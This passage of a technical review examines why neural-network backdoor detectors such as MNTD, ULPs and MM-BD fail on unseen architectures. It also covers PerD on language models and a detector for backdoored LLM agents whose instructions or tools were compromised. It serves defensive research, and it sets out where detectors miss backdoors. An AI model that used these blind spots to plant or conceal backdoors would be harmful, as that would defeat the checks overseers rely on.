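Some AUCs are well below chance. On GTSRB, ULPs score 0.32 on EfficientNetB0 against BadNets and 0.31 against Blended. They score 0.31 and 0.34 against two subtler attacks, WaNet, which warps the image slightly, and BppAttack, which reduces its colour depth. At these AUCs, a benign EfficientNetB0 gets a higher suspicion score than a backdoored one in about two thirds of pairs. In the linear model from the first section, this corresponds to a backdoor effect $w\cdot v_a$ with the wrong sign. The four results are not independent, because Yang and colleagues reused the same benign target models, so a single group of benign networks with unusually high scores could explain all of them.

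#### ImageNet is an exception

On ImageNet, MNTD's average score against BadNets is only 0.07 lower on unseen architectures than on seen ones, and against Blended it is slightly higher. Its best ImageNet score is 0.92, on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, even though every network in the training pool was convolutional. Its worst is 0.58, on ResNet18, which was in the pool.

This doesn't fit well with the simple explanation that unfamiliar architectures make detectors fail. The transformers started from pretrained weights, which may explain the result. Networks that share a starting point may differ less from one another, which would make a backdoor easier to detect. Yang and colleagues don't test this. The ImageNet scores are also less precise, because they are based on 64 backdoored targets for each attack and architecture. If there were as many benign targets, the margin of error on a score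 of 0.76 is about ±0.08.

The separate AUCs may also overstate how useful MNTD would be to a buyer who doesn't know the architecture, as in the earlier example with architectures A and B. Yang and colleagues give one overall AUC for each test, which seems to pool the models of all architectures. Against Blended on ImageNet, MNTD's eight separate AUCs average 0.77, but its overall AUC is 0.70. This suggests its typical score shifts between architectures.

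MNTD's advantage on ImageNet also shrinks when the defender knows less about the training data. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues trained the detector on networks for ten ImageNet classes and tested it on networks for ten different classes. On seen architectures this made almost no difference. The average AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.82 for BadNets and from 0.75 to 0.74 for Blended. On unseen architectures it fell from 0.76 to 0.66 and from 0.78 to 0.67. A detector that could cope with either a new architecture or new classes had much more trouble with both together. (One figure in that table looks doubtful. MNTD's AUC on ViT-L/32 is 0.6366 for both attacks, which may be a copying error.)

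#### The attack matters too

MNTD's performance on an unseen architecture depends heavily on the backdoor. On GTSRB, its AUC on MobileNetV2 is 0.57 for BadNets and 0.55 for Blended, but 0.83 for WaNet and 0.88 for BppAttack. This is probably partly because WaNet and BppAttack leave a clearer mark on the outputs. On the two architectures in that test that MNTD was trained on, its AUCs for these two backdoors are 0.98 or higher.

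The attacks rank differently on ShuffleNetV2, where Blended is the easiest of the four to detect (AUC 0.77) and BadNets is the hardest (0.52). So no single number describes how much harder detection becomes when an architecture is missing from the pool.

### The same architecture, seen and unseen

Comparing seen architectures with unseen ones can mislead, because some architectures may be harder to inspect than others. MobileNetV2, for example, might be hard to inspect even if the defender had trained on it.

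Yang and colleagues trained the detectors on eight pools of two to four architectures each and tested every detector on all six architectures, using the GTSRB dataset and the BadNets attack. They ran this experiment for another purpose, but four of the architectures are in some pools and missing from others. For each of those four, we can therefore compare detectors that were trained on it with detectors that were not. The table gives the range of AUCs across pools.

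| Architecture | MNTD, in the pool | MNTD, not in the pool | ULPs, in the pool | ULPs, not in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | 0.97–0.98 | 0.53–0.55 | 0.92–0.95 | 0.47–0.58 |
| SENet18 | 0.84–0.91 | 0.65–0.72 | 0.67–0.82 | 0.47–0.65 |
| ResNet18 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.69–0.85 | 0.64–0.79 | 0.59–0.64 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.80–0.88 | 0.55–0.57 | 0.60–0.79 | 0.53–0.55 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | – | 0.47–0.82 | – | 0.55–0.82 |
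| EfficientNetB0 | – | 0.47–0.68 | – | 0.29–0.76 |

For each architecture, MNTD scores higher with every training pool that includes it than with any pool that leaves it out. The most striking case is the Simple CNN, which is the easiest architecture for MNTD when it is in the pool and close to the hardest when it isn't, so its low scores can't come from the network being hard to inspect.

This is the clearest measurement of the loss, at least for one dataset and one attack. On average, MNTD loses 0.44 on the Simple CNN, 0.29 on MobileNetV2, 0.18 on SENet18 and 0.17 on ResNet18. The last two losses are the smallest, possibly because both architectures are residual networks and most pools that left out one included the other. The pattern is similar but less clear for ULPs.

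ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 were never in a training pool, so we can't tell how well either detector would do if it were trained on them. This matters most for EfficientNetB0, whose GTSRB scores are among the worst in the study, because it might be a difficult architecture even for detectors trained on it.

### Why the two tests disagree

The two groups tested the same detector and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Their tests differ in too many ways to isolate the reason, but some explanations fit the data better than others.

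The choice of architectures in the pool seems to matter more than their number. Number is the natural first guess, because Xu and colleagues trained on five architectures and Yang and colleagues on three, and the eight pools give it some support. The table shows MNTD's AUC on the two architectures that no pool contained.

| Architectures in the pool | ShuffleNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|
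| Simple CNN, SENet18 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Simple CNN, MobileNetV2 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| ResNet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Simple CNN, SENet18, ResNet18 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Simple CNN, MobileNetV2, ResNet18 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Simple CNN, SENet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| MobileNetV2, SENet18, ResNet18 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Simple CNN, SENet18, ResNet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

A detector trained on two architectures can do better on an unseen one than a detector trained on three. Training on ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 gives 0.72 on ShuffleNetV2, while training on the Simple CNN, SENet18 and ResNet18 gives 0.52. The main experiment uses this three-architecture pool, which is the second worst of those compared. The worst is the only other pool without MobileNetV2. MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 both split convolutions into steps that need less computation, so it makes sense that training on one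 would help with the other.

Adding the Simple CNN to the other three architectures lowers MNTD's AUC from 0.82 to 0.75 on ShuffleNetV2 and from 0.68 to 0.56 on EfficientNetB0. A shallow network may pull the queries towards differences that don't exist in deeper ones. Xu and colleagues had no shallow network in their pools, and most of those pools included a MobileNet. The GTSRB results suggest that this mix was favourable.

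The dataset explains more of the disagreement. On ImageNet, which both groups used, MNTD averaged 0.85 (about ±0.06) on unseen architectures in the first test and 0.76 to 0.78 in the second. These results are fairly close, given that the second also has some error. Xu and colleagues did not test unseen architectures on GTSRB, MNIST or CIFAR-10, where MNTD later did worst. Image size may play a part, since the second study used images 224 pixels a side for ImageNet and 28 or 32 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but neither group varied size alone.

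The number of classes also differs. For dogs versus cats, which has two classes, MNTD uses 20 features, but only ten can vary freely because each pair of probabilities adds up to 1. Ten queries on GTSRB's 43 classes would give 430 features, of which 420 could vary freely. That leaves far more room for quirks of individual architectures that a detector could rely on. But the number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because MNTD's average loss against BadNets ranges from 0.07 to 0.17 across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the second group's ImageNet task, which all have ten classes.

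The tests also differed in smaller ways. The first made its target backdoors with the same recipe as its shadow models, while the second used specific attacks. The defender had 10% of the training data in the first test and 45% in the second, which should have favoured the second. The number of shadow models on ImageNet was similar (320 and 384), so it probably doesn't explain much there.

Settling the matter would require running Xu and colleagues' leave-one-out test on GTSRB, with a few hundred target models for each architecture. Until then, it is most reasonable to read both results as roughly right for their own conditions. Xu and colleagues generalised from a case where MNTD does well, while the later study's main table gives most weight to cases where it does badly.

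### Text classifiers

Research on text models suggests that the architecture effect depends on which outputs the detector reads. *PerD* (García Soto, Chen and Koushanfar, 2022) inspected language models from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each model used one of three architectures (RoBERTa, DistilBERT or ELECTRA) and did one of three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, labelling the names in a text, or answering questions about a passage.

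PerD inserts an extra token into many ordinary texts, rather than optimising a set of queries, and records how far the model's confidence drops on each one. A histogram of these drops serves as the model's feature vector, which a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) uses to label the model as benign or backdoored. In the first version, the defender optimises the token to disturb the model, which requires access to its parameters. A simpler version uses random noise instead. García Soto and colleagues report that this version needs only the model's inputs and outputs and mostly worked better than the first.

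They noticed that the histograms for film reviews looked different for each architecture, while those for question answering looked much more alike. So they compared one detector trained on all three architectures with a separate detector for each. The AUCs below come from cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out some of the training models for testing.

| Task | Models per architecture | One shared detector | Separate detectors |
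|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 20 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Labelling names | 18 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Question answering | 32 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

On question answering, the shared detector did better than separate ones. Separate detectors worked almost perfectly for DistilBERT and ELECTRA, but the one for RoBERTa reached only 0.73, and García Soto and colleagues couldn't find settings that separated its models. Pooling all three architectures largely removed this problem. Examples from the other two architectures seem to have helped with RoBERTa, which is the reverse of an architecture confound.

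The reason may be what PerD measured. Most of the backdoors in that task made the model reply that the passage contained no answer, and García Soto and colleagues mainly measured the output for "no answer". Features closely tied to the backdoor's effect may be more similar across architectures than general measures of confidence are. They didn't compare other outputs on the same models, so this remains a guess.

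The evidence is thin. García Soto and colleagues concluded that separate detectors were better for film reviews, but the cross-validated scores are identical. The difference comes from a validation set of 12 models, where the AUCs were 0.89 and 0.92. The shared detector also had three times as many training models as each separate one, which would help it on every task. All three architectures were in the training data throughout, so the study doesn't show how PerD would perform on an architecture it wasn't trained on.

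### Agents built on different language models

Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, reports an even larger failure for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as file readers and web search. The detector uses a record of the agent's run to compute 51 features, including how long each step took, which tools the agent used and in what order, and how much data passed through them.

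The experiment covered six language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS 120B, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek Chat V3.1. Sanna collected about 100 benign and 100 backdoored runs for each, 1,198 in total, then trained a detector on each model's runs and tested it on all six models. Accuracy averaged 92.7% when the training and test runs came from the same model. When they came from different models, it averaged 49.2%, about the same as guessing, since half of the runs were backdoored. The best cross-model result, from training on GPT-OSS 120B and testing on GPT-5.1, was only 54.0%.

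This resembles the GTSRB result, but it differs in what it measures in two ways. First, the attacks changed the agent's instructions or tools, not the weights of the six language models, so they are not backdoors in the sense used elsewhere in this report. In some runs, Sanna put three to five examples of malicious behaviour into the agent's instructions. In others, compromised tools secretly logged the data they handled.

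The models also differ in much more than architecture. They come from five companies and were trained on different data. Sanna reached them through an online service, so the time a step takes depends on the provider's hardware and how busy it is. Timing features were the least stable group. Four features had a standard deviation across models of more than 80% of their mean, and Sanna blames the timing features for the gap. That is plausible, but removing them and checking whether transfer improves would test it directly. Sanna leaves the search for features that work across models to future work.

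A detector with 49.2% accuracy could still have a high AUC. Suppose every run on a new model is slower than any run in the training data. A detector that treats slowness as suspicious might flag all of them and be right half the time. It could still rank every backdoored run above every benign one, giving an AUC of 1, and a new threshold would fix its accuracy. Alternatively, backdoors might look different on each model. Sanna found that the most informative feature was data-flow complexity for GPT-5.1 and average step duration for Grok. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies.

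As a remedy, Sanna proposes training a random forest on all six models and adding the model's identity as a 52nd feature, so that the forest can learn what is normal for each model. This raised accuracy to 90.6%, and Sanna argues that a detector needs the model's identity when an organisation uses several language models.

The study's own comparison undercuts that claim. Training on all six models without the identity feature gave 89.8%. Adding the feature raised this by 0.8 points, or about ten runs out of 1,198, which could easily be chance. Nearly all of the improvement came from including every model in the training data. The forest may not need the identity feature because the timings probably already indicate which model is running.

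Even a detector with 90.6% accuracy would be hard to use in practice. Sanna considers a company with 10,000 agent sessions a day, of which 1% are backdoored. If the detector were equally accurate on both kinds of session, it would catch about 91 of the 100 backdoored sessions and raise about 930 false alarms each day.

A more basic problem for a buyer with black-box access is that the remedy requires knowing which model is behind the service and having around 200 labelled runs from it. The identity feature has no useful value for a seventh model, and Sanna didn't test one. The defender therefore has to collect data from each new model and train on it, and detection on an unfamiliar model stays as poor as before.

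## Is architecture really the cause of the failure?

Yang and colleagues blame architecture for the failure, but low scores could also mean that some architectures are hard to inspect whatever the detector was trained on. Their data contain evidence for both causes. On GTSRB, leaving an architecture out of the training pool is enough to make MNTD fail on it. But MM-BD, a detector with no training pool, also does much worse on several architectures left out of MNTD's pool.

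### Shifted scores and lost separation

A shift in scores between architectures can make a cut-off useless without lowering the AUC within either architecture. Suppose benign models score 0.30 and backdoored models 0.40 on a seen architecture, but 0.55 and 0.65 on an unseen one. A cut-off of 0.35 then flags every model with the unseen architecture, although the AUC within that architecture is still 1.

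Real scores vary around their averages. If they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in both groups, and $\Delta$ is the average backdoored score minus the average benign score, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The shift from 0.30 to 0.55 doesn't appear in the formula. With $\sigma = 0.03$, a gap of 0.10 gives an AUC of 0.99 on either architecture. If the gap shrinks to 0.01, the AUC falls to 0.59. If benign models score 0.02 higher than backdoored ones on average, it is 0.32.

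If the AUC within one architecture is near 0.5, the gap between the detector's scores for clean and backdoored models has disappeared. The separate clusters in the t-SNE plots can't explain this alone, because a cluster's position, like the shift from 0.30 to 0.55, affects clean and backdoored models alike.

### Changing only the training pool

One way to test the causal claim is to keep the inspected networks the same and change the detector's training pool. Yang and colleagues report this comparison for BadNets on GTSRB, with two runs of each detector.

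| Target architecture | MNTD, first run | MNTD, second run | ULPs, first run | ULPs, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | 0.976 | 0.967 | 0.945 | 0.920 |
| SENet18 | 0.544 | 0.862 | 0.463 | 0.701 |
| ResNet18 | 0.553 | 0.740 | 0.563 | 0.590 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.466 | 0.529 | 0.533 | 0.536 |

The first run appears to use a pool containing only the Simple CNN, and the second adds SENet18. The second run's scores support this reading because they are within 0.05 of those from a later experiment that used exactly these two architectures.

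Adding SENet18 to the pool raises MNTD's AUC on it by 0.32. The outputs of backdoored SENet18 networks must therefore contain a usable trace of the backdoor, which the first detector missed. MNTD's AUC on the still-unseen ResNet18 also rises by 0.19, probably because ResNet18 and SENet18 are both residual networks.

Adding an architecture also adds shadow models, and a larger training set could raise scores on every architecture. MobileNetV2's scores barely change, which is evidence against this as the main explanation. A better check is to swap one architecture for another and keep the size of the pool fixed. Two of the eight pools in the previous section differ only in that one contains the Simple CNN and the other MobileNetV2. Both also contain SENet18 and ResNet18.

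| Target architecture | MNTD, pool with Simple CNN | MNTD, pool with MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| SENet18 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| ResNet18 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Swapping the two architectures reverses which one has the higher score. For ULPs, the AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.58 on the Simple CNN and rises from 0.55 to 0.78 on MobileNetV2. This is the best available evidence that architecture causes the failure, because a fixed property of the target networks, such as low accuracy or weak backdoors, could not make each architecture easy with one pool and hard with the other.

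As a rough estimate from the same data, most of MNTD's gap between ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 comes from the mismatch between pool and target. In the main experiment, MNTD scores 0.32 higher on ResNet18, which is in the pool, than on MobileNetV2, which isn't. When both are in a pool of four architectures, the difference is 0.07.

The swap doesn't separate architecture from the networks' other traits. Adding MobileNetV2 to the pool also adds whatever else is typical of the study's MobileNetV2 networks, such as their accuracy, their confidence and how closely they fit the training data. The experiment shows that MNTD needs examples resembling the target, but not that the resemblance has to be in the layers and connections.

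### A detector without a training pool

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, introduced a detector that needs neither shadow models nor clean images. It looks for a class that the network can favour by an unusually wide margin. If $g_c(x)$ is the logit for class $c$ on input $x$, the maximum margin for that class is

$$r_c = \max_{x}\Big[\,g_c(x) - \max_{k\neq c} g_k(x)\Big]$$

where $x$ can be any possible image, including one that resembles nothing real. The detector starts from 30 random images, changes each one step by step to widen the margin, and keeps the largest value it reaches.

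A linear classifier shows why a backdoor might widen the margin of its target class. Suppose that training gives every image's labelled class a lead of at least $\tau$ over the other classes. A clean image $x$ from class $s$ then satisfies $(w_s-w_t)\cdot x \ge \tau$, where $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the weights for class $s$ and the attacker's target class $t$. The attacker adds a trigger $v$ and changes the label to $t$, so the poisoned copy satisfies $(w_t-w_s)\cdot(x+v) \ge \tau$. Adding the two inequalities gives

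$$(w_t-w_s)\cdot v \ge 2\tau$$

The trigger alone gives the target class a lead of at least $2\tau$ over the original class, while an ordinary image guarantees its class a lead of only $\tau$. For deep networks, Wang and colleagues argue that the repeated trigger causes overfitting, which raises the target class's logit and suppresses the others. This argument doesn't determine how strong the effect will be in any particular architecture.

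To decide whether the largest margin, $r_{\max}$, is suspicious, the detector fits a gamma distribution $H_0$ to the margins of the other classes and computes

$$p = 1 - H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

for a network with $K$ classes. It flags the network if $p < 0.05$. With ten classes, the top margin has to lie above the 99.4th percentile of the fitted distribution. The cut-off adapts to each network. If an architecture doubles all its logits, every margin doubles, the fitted distribution stretches by the same factor and $p$ stays the same. So a difference in overall confidence shouldn't affect the verdict.

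Wang and colleagues' main experiments used one architecture per dataset, such as ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and MobileNet for GTSRB, so they could not reveal an effect of architecture. Yang and colleagues later tested MM-BD against BadNets on many architectures. They describe MM-BD as a black-box method, but its search uses gradients, which a service that returns only outputs doesn't supply. The table gives the AUCs they report for eight architectures.

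| Architecture | GTSRB | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet18 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ResNet18 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| ViT-B/16 | – | – | – | 0.48 |
| ViT-B/32 | – | – | – | 0.53 |
| ViT-L/32 | – | – | – | 0.47 |

MM-BD isn't trained on other networks, so its low scores can't come from a training mismatch. It can therefore serve as a kind of placebo test for the comparison between seen and unseen architectures. On the three smaller datasets, MNTD's pool included SENet18 and ResNet18 but not MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 or EfficientNetB0. Whether an architecture was in that pool should not affect MM-BD's scores. Yet on GTSRB, MM-BD averages 0.95 on the first two architectures and 0.68 on the other three, a gap of 0.28.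 MNTD's gap for the same architectures is 0.34. On CIFAR-10, MM-BD's gap is 0.33 and MNTD's is only 0.14, while on MNIST they are 0.07 and 0.15.

Yang and colleagues chose the seen architectures at random, and the ones they drew seem to be easier to inspect than the rest. The main comparison between seen and unseen architectures may therefore overstate how much the missing training examples hurt detection. The swap experiment avoids this problem because it compares each architecture with itself.

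#### What MM-BD's scores near 0.5 mean

These AUCs may have been computed from yes-or-no verdicts rather than ranked scores. Verdicts on 256 benign and 256 backdoored models would give multiples of 1/512, and verdicts on 64 of each would give multiples of 1/128. Nearly all the reported AUCs fit this pattern, with multiples of 1/512 on the smaller datasets and 1/128 on ImageNet. An AUC computed from ranked scores would match a multiple of 1/512 to four decimal places only about one time in 20.

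With yes-or-no verdicts, the AUC is the average of two rates: the share of backdoored models flagged and the share of benign models passed. Wang and colleagues' own results for a patch attack on ResNet-18, again on CIFAR-10, fit this reading. MM-BD flagged all of the backdoored networks and passed 86.7% of the benign ones, which averages to 0.93, close to the AUC of 0.94 reported in the later study.

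If this is right, the low scores are ambiguous in the same way as the example with the cut-off at 0.35. A detector that flags no vision transformers would score 0.5, even if backdoored ones always had a smaller $p$ than clean ones. The scores show that MM-BD's standard cut-off fails on these architectures, but backdoors may still change the models' margins. The search for the maximum margin might also work less well in a transformer. Publishing the $p$-values would show whether backdoored models still tend to have smaller values than clean ones.

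#### Hard for which detector?

Other detectors do well on vision transformers. MNTD has its best ImageNet score on one, as the previous section described. The detector in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) perfectly separated 14 clean from 14 poisoned vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and did equally well on WideResNet, a convolutional architecture. The samples are small and the experiment covered one architecture at a time, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that backdoors in transformers are generally hidden from detectors.

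*Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) reports a case where the trigger is easier to locate in transformers than in convolutional networks. The researchers fed backdoored networks images that contained the trigger, then used an interpretation method to map which parts of the image influenced the answer. The map highlighted the trigger patch in transformers but didn't locate it effectively in convolutional networks. Locating a trigger in an image that contains it is a different task from inspecting a network without knowing the trigger, but the result shows that the order of difficulty can reverse when the method changes.

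Detectors that analyse a network's weights have their own difficult cases. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme behind the TrojAI competition, found that weight analysis works best on smaller models. On large, complex architectures, the statistical signs of a backdoor become too faint to detect. So it makes more sense to call an architecture hard for a particular detector than hard in general.

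### Other differences between the networks

Networks of different architectures also differ in accuracy, in how well their backdoors work and in how they were trained. Any of these could affect detection.

Accuracy is the weakest candidate. MNTD's scores can differ greatly between architectures with nearly equal accuracy, as in the earlier comparison of ResNet18 and MobileNetV2. A mismatch in accuracy between shadow and target models doesn't predict the failures either. On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues' benign shadow models averaged 73% accuracy and the target models 84%. This is by far the largest mismatch of the four datasets, yet MNTD's loss on unseen architectures is smallest there.

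Attack success is a more plausible explanation, since a backdoor that barely works should leave little trace. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a clean-label attack, which poisons only images from the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. They varied the share of poisoned images to produce backdoors of different strengths in the same architecture.

| Attack success | Networks detected by MM-BD |
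|---|---|
| 11% | 1 of 10 |
| 65% | 6 of 10 |
| 88% | 8 of 10 |
| 94% | 10 of 10 |

Attack success can also vary with architecture. WaNet succeeded 96% of the time in Wang and colleagues' test on PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports 31% for the same attack on a Swin transformer. Each study used its own training settings, so architecture may not account for the whole difference. The BAN detector, which has access to the network's weights, still detected the weak backdoors, so a low success rate doesn't always prevent detection.

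Yang and colleagues don't report attack success for each architecture, but their averages limit how low it could be for any one of them. On GTSRB, the backdoors in the target models succeeded 99.6% of the time on average. If the six architectures count equally and five of them reached 100%, the sixth would still be at about 98%, so weak backdoors can't explain the near-chance scores there. On CIFAR-10, the average is 87.7%, and the same calculation allows one architecture to fall as low as 26%, so weak backdoors could still be a cause of low scores on that dataset.

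#### Training intensity

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) show how much training alone can matter. They attacked only RoBERTa-base language models, so architecture played no part. They planted backdoors at three levels of training intensity. At the moderate level, they poisoned 3% of the training texts and stopped when the attack succeeded 70% of the time. The aggressive level used the same 3%, but with five times the learning rate and 200 epochs of training. At the conservative level, they poisoned only 0.5% and lowered the learning rate.

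One of the detectors, a random forest trained on 100 example networks, went from detecting 100% of backdoored networks to 0% on a hate speech dataset when the training intensity changed. In a t-SNE plot, the aggressively trained networks lay far from the forest's training examples. Yang and colleagues also report a separate cluster and a failed detector, which they link to a change in architecture, but here the architecture was held constant.

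The parallel is limited because the random forest used statistics of each layer's weights. Yan and colleagues attribute the shift to larger changes in the weights, and outputs may not shift as much. They also measured the share of backdoored networks that the forest flagged at a fixed cut-off, so a shift in scores could produce the fall to 0% even if backdoored networks still scored higher than clean ones. But the result undermines the inference from clusters to architecture. If one architecture fits its training data more closely than another under the same settings, part of what looks like an architecture effect may be a difference in training intensity. Yang and colleagues don't compare training intensity across architectures.

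#### Benign networks that look backdoored

AUC can also fall because benign models score too high. Reese and colleagues found that clean networks often develop vulnerabilities by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these "natural Trojans" much like planted backdoors. If models of one architecture tend to learn more of them, benign models of that architecture would score too high even with a detector trained on it.

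Wang and colleagues deliberately produced a false alarm by training a benign CIFAR-10 network with an added incentive to widen the margin of one class. Its accuracy was 91.4%, about the same as other benign networks, but MM-BD flagged it with a $p$-value of $1.2\times10^{-11}$. No ordinary developer would use that training objective, but the example shows that a detector can flag a benign network as backdoored even when its accuracy is normal. Natural Trojans could explain ULPs' reversed rankings of EfficientNetB0 networks, but nobody has tested whether these Trojans are more common in that architecture.

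### How to separate the causes

A decisive experiment would extend the swap to every architecture. Six architectures allow 20 different pools of three. Each architecture appears in ten of these pools and is missing from the other ten. If every pool contains equal numbers of benign and backdoored models of each architecture, the cost of leaving out architecture $a$ is

$$M_a = \overline{\mathrm{AUC}}_a(\text{in the pool}) - \overline{\mathrm{AUC}}_a(\text{not in the pool})$$

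where each term averages the AUC on architecture $a$ over ten pools. The first term also shows how hard the architecture is when the detector has trained on it. Yang and colleagues ran four of the 20 pools, and none included ShuffleNetV2 or EfficientNetB0.

The researchers should also match the networks for accuracy and attack success across architectures, for example by keeping only those within a narrow range of both. They should randomly vary the learning rate, training length and poisoning rate within each architecture, in both the shadow and the target models. The pool would then contain lightly and heavily trained networks of every seen architecture, so if detection were still worse on an unseen architecture, the drop would be harder to attribute to training. Matching does change the question slightly, because it removes any effect an architecture has on detection by making networks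 less accurate.

Measuring the architecture signal requires a probe, a classifier trained to predict a model's architecture from its output features and tested on new models. The probe should not be used to train the detector. If distinctive features cause the failure, detection performance should drop most on the architectures that the probe rarely confuses with those in the pool.

A more direct measure is the change that a backdoor makes to each architecture's average features, which is $v_a$ in the simplified model of the first section. The researchers can estimate it by subtracting the average for benign models from the average for backdoored ones. If these changes point in similar directions for two architectures, part of what a detector learns from one applies to the other. If they point in unrelated directions, a detector could fail even when the benign models of both architectures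 have similar features.

A further test would keep the trained queries and fit a new classifier for each unseen architecture, using labelled models of that architecture. If the new classifier works, the queries still bring out the backdoor, and the old classifier was misclassifying the responses. If it fails, the queries themselves don't suit the architecture. These measurements and accuracy at a fixed cut-off would together distinguish the main explanations.

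| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| High AUC but poor accuracy at the old cut-off | Shifted scores |
| Low AUC only when the architecture is missing from the pool | Mismatch between pool and target |
| Low AUC even when the architecture is in the pool | An architecture that is hard for this detector |
| A loss that disappears after matching and varied training | Accuracy, attack strength or training intensity |

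The experiment is practical to run. Yang and colleagues report an average of 15 minutes to train a network and about half an hour to train MNTD on GTSRB. With 512 shadow models and 512 target models for each of six architectures, training the networks would take about eight days on the eight graphics cards they used. Training MNTD five times on each of the 20 pools would add roughly 50 hours.

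## What can be done without training the features to ignore architecture?

MNTD detects backdoors in MobileNetV2 networks when its training pool includes that architecture and misses most of them when it doesn't, so a defender can try training on more architectures. The defender can also try to identify the target's architecture first, fit the queries to each model, or compare two models trained for the same task. Some of these methods require the model's weights, which a buyer with black-box access doesn't have.

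### Training on more architectures

Adding an architecture to the pool helps with that architecture, but the effect on others is less predictable. It can even make MNTD worse on them, as it did in Yang and colleagues' GTSRB pools.

Each added architecture needs its own shadow models, and at Yang and colleagues' average of 15 minutes per network, training 512 of them takes 128 hours on a single graphics card. The defender also has to choose the architectures in advance, and an online service may use a private design that nobody outside the company can copy.

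Kolouri and colleagues tried a cheaper substitute. Developers often train image classifiers on shifted and rotated copies of each picture so that the classifier learns to ignore position. Kolouri and colleagues wanted the same effect for architecture, but there was no established way to make altered copies of a network. They used random dropout on the shadow models. If $m$ is a random pattern of disabled units and $\mathcal{R}_i^{(m)}(X)$ is the output of shadow model $i$ with those units switched off, the training objective becomes

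$$\min_{X,\;\theta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_m\Big[L\big(\mathrm{META}(\mathcal{R}_i^{(m)}(X);\theta),\, b_i\big)\Big]$$

(This leaves out the penalty that keeps the queries smooth.) Dropout changes each shadow model slightly at every step, so the detector can't rely on the exact outputs of any one network. Dropout adds almost no computation.

Kolouri and colleagues don't compare detectors trained with and without dropout, so its effect is unknown. There is reason to expect a small effect, because a ResNet with some of its units switched off keeps the same depth, filter sizes and shortcuts. Dropout therefore imitates a change in width much better than a change from a ResNet to a VGG. The version of ULPs that Yang and colleagues tested scored near chance on unseen GTSRB architectures, so if it used dropout, the dropout wasn't enough to prevent this.

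### Identifying the architecture first

Since outputs reveal a network's architecture, a defender could train a separate detector for each of several architectures, identify the target's architecture with a metamodel like the one Oh and colleagues built, and apply the matching detector. This requires only black-box access to the target.

Occasional mistakes in the first step would do little harm. Suppose that a matching detector catches 90% of backdoored models and a mismatched one catches 50%. If the metamodel is right 90% of the time, which is about what Oh and colleagues achieved for families of ImageNet classifiers, the whole system catches

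$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.86$$

or 86% of them. But if the target has an architecture that nobody included in training, the metamodel still has to pick one of the architectures it knows. Every choice is wrong, and the system catches only 50%.

The defender could let the metamodel output "unknown". This would warn the buyer not to trust the score, but would leave the model uninspected. The defender could instead predict separate attributes, such as the number of layers or the use of max-pooling, and then train shadow models with those attributes. This might work for new combinations of familiar parts, since Oh and colleagues' metamodel kept most of its accuracy on networks deeper than any in its training set. It wouldn't work for a new kind of part, because the metamodel would have no label for it, as with a transformer's attention layers if the metamodel was trained only on convolutional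 networks.

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to specialised detectors for language models. A defender who doesn't know what kind of model will arrive has no reliable way to choose among the detectors. The paper concludes that the defender needs one detector trained on many settings. Sanna's detector for AI agents has the same weakness because it takes the model's identity as an input.

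### Choosing different queries

Huang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *One-Pixel Signature*, use queries that, unlike MNTD's, need no tuning on shadow models. They start from a plain image, such as a black one, and change one pixel at a time. For each pixel $(i,j)$ they try every brightness value $v$ and record the highest probability that the network $f$ gives to each class $k$:

$$S_k(i,j) = \max_{v\in[0,1]}\; p_f\big(y=k \mid I_{i,j,v}\big)$$

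Here $I_{i,j,v}$ is the plain image with that one pixel set to $v$. This gives one map per class, the same size as the input image, and together the maps form the network's signature. A convolutional network then learns to classify signatures, using 300 clean and 300 backdoored networks as examples.

The signatures of backdoored networks tend to have higher peaks. On MNIST, the highest value in the average signature was 0.27 for clean networks and 0.33 for backdoored ones. The corresponding values were 0.03 and 0.08 on GTSRB, and 0.07 and 0.90 on ImageNet.

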